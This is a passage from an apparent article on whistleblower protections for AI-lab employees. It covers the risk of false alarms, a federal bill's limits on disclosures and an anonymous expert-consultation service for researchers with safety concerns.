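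Employees can also raise false alarms. If the coding model helps hospitals find and repair weaknesses, delaying it by a month also harms people, even if no one can identify them. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also report a danger first, so that the 90-day presumption makes the company reluctant to dismiss her. The reasonable-belief requirement screens out some of these reports, but experts disagree so much about AI risk that a court could find many alarming beliefs reasonable.

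Employees pose the greatest risk to companies when they decide for themselves which outsiders need inside information, as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 allegedly did. The federal bill would probably not protect such disclosures.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an employee anonymously put a question to independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together, without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether a certain kind of test would detect a model's ability to attack hospital networks, and drop her objection if the answer reassured her. But if her concern depends on an unpublished result from her own lab, the experts can't assess it unless she breaks her confidentiality agreement.
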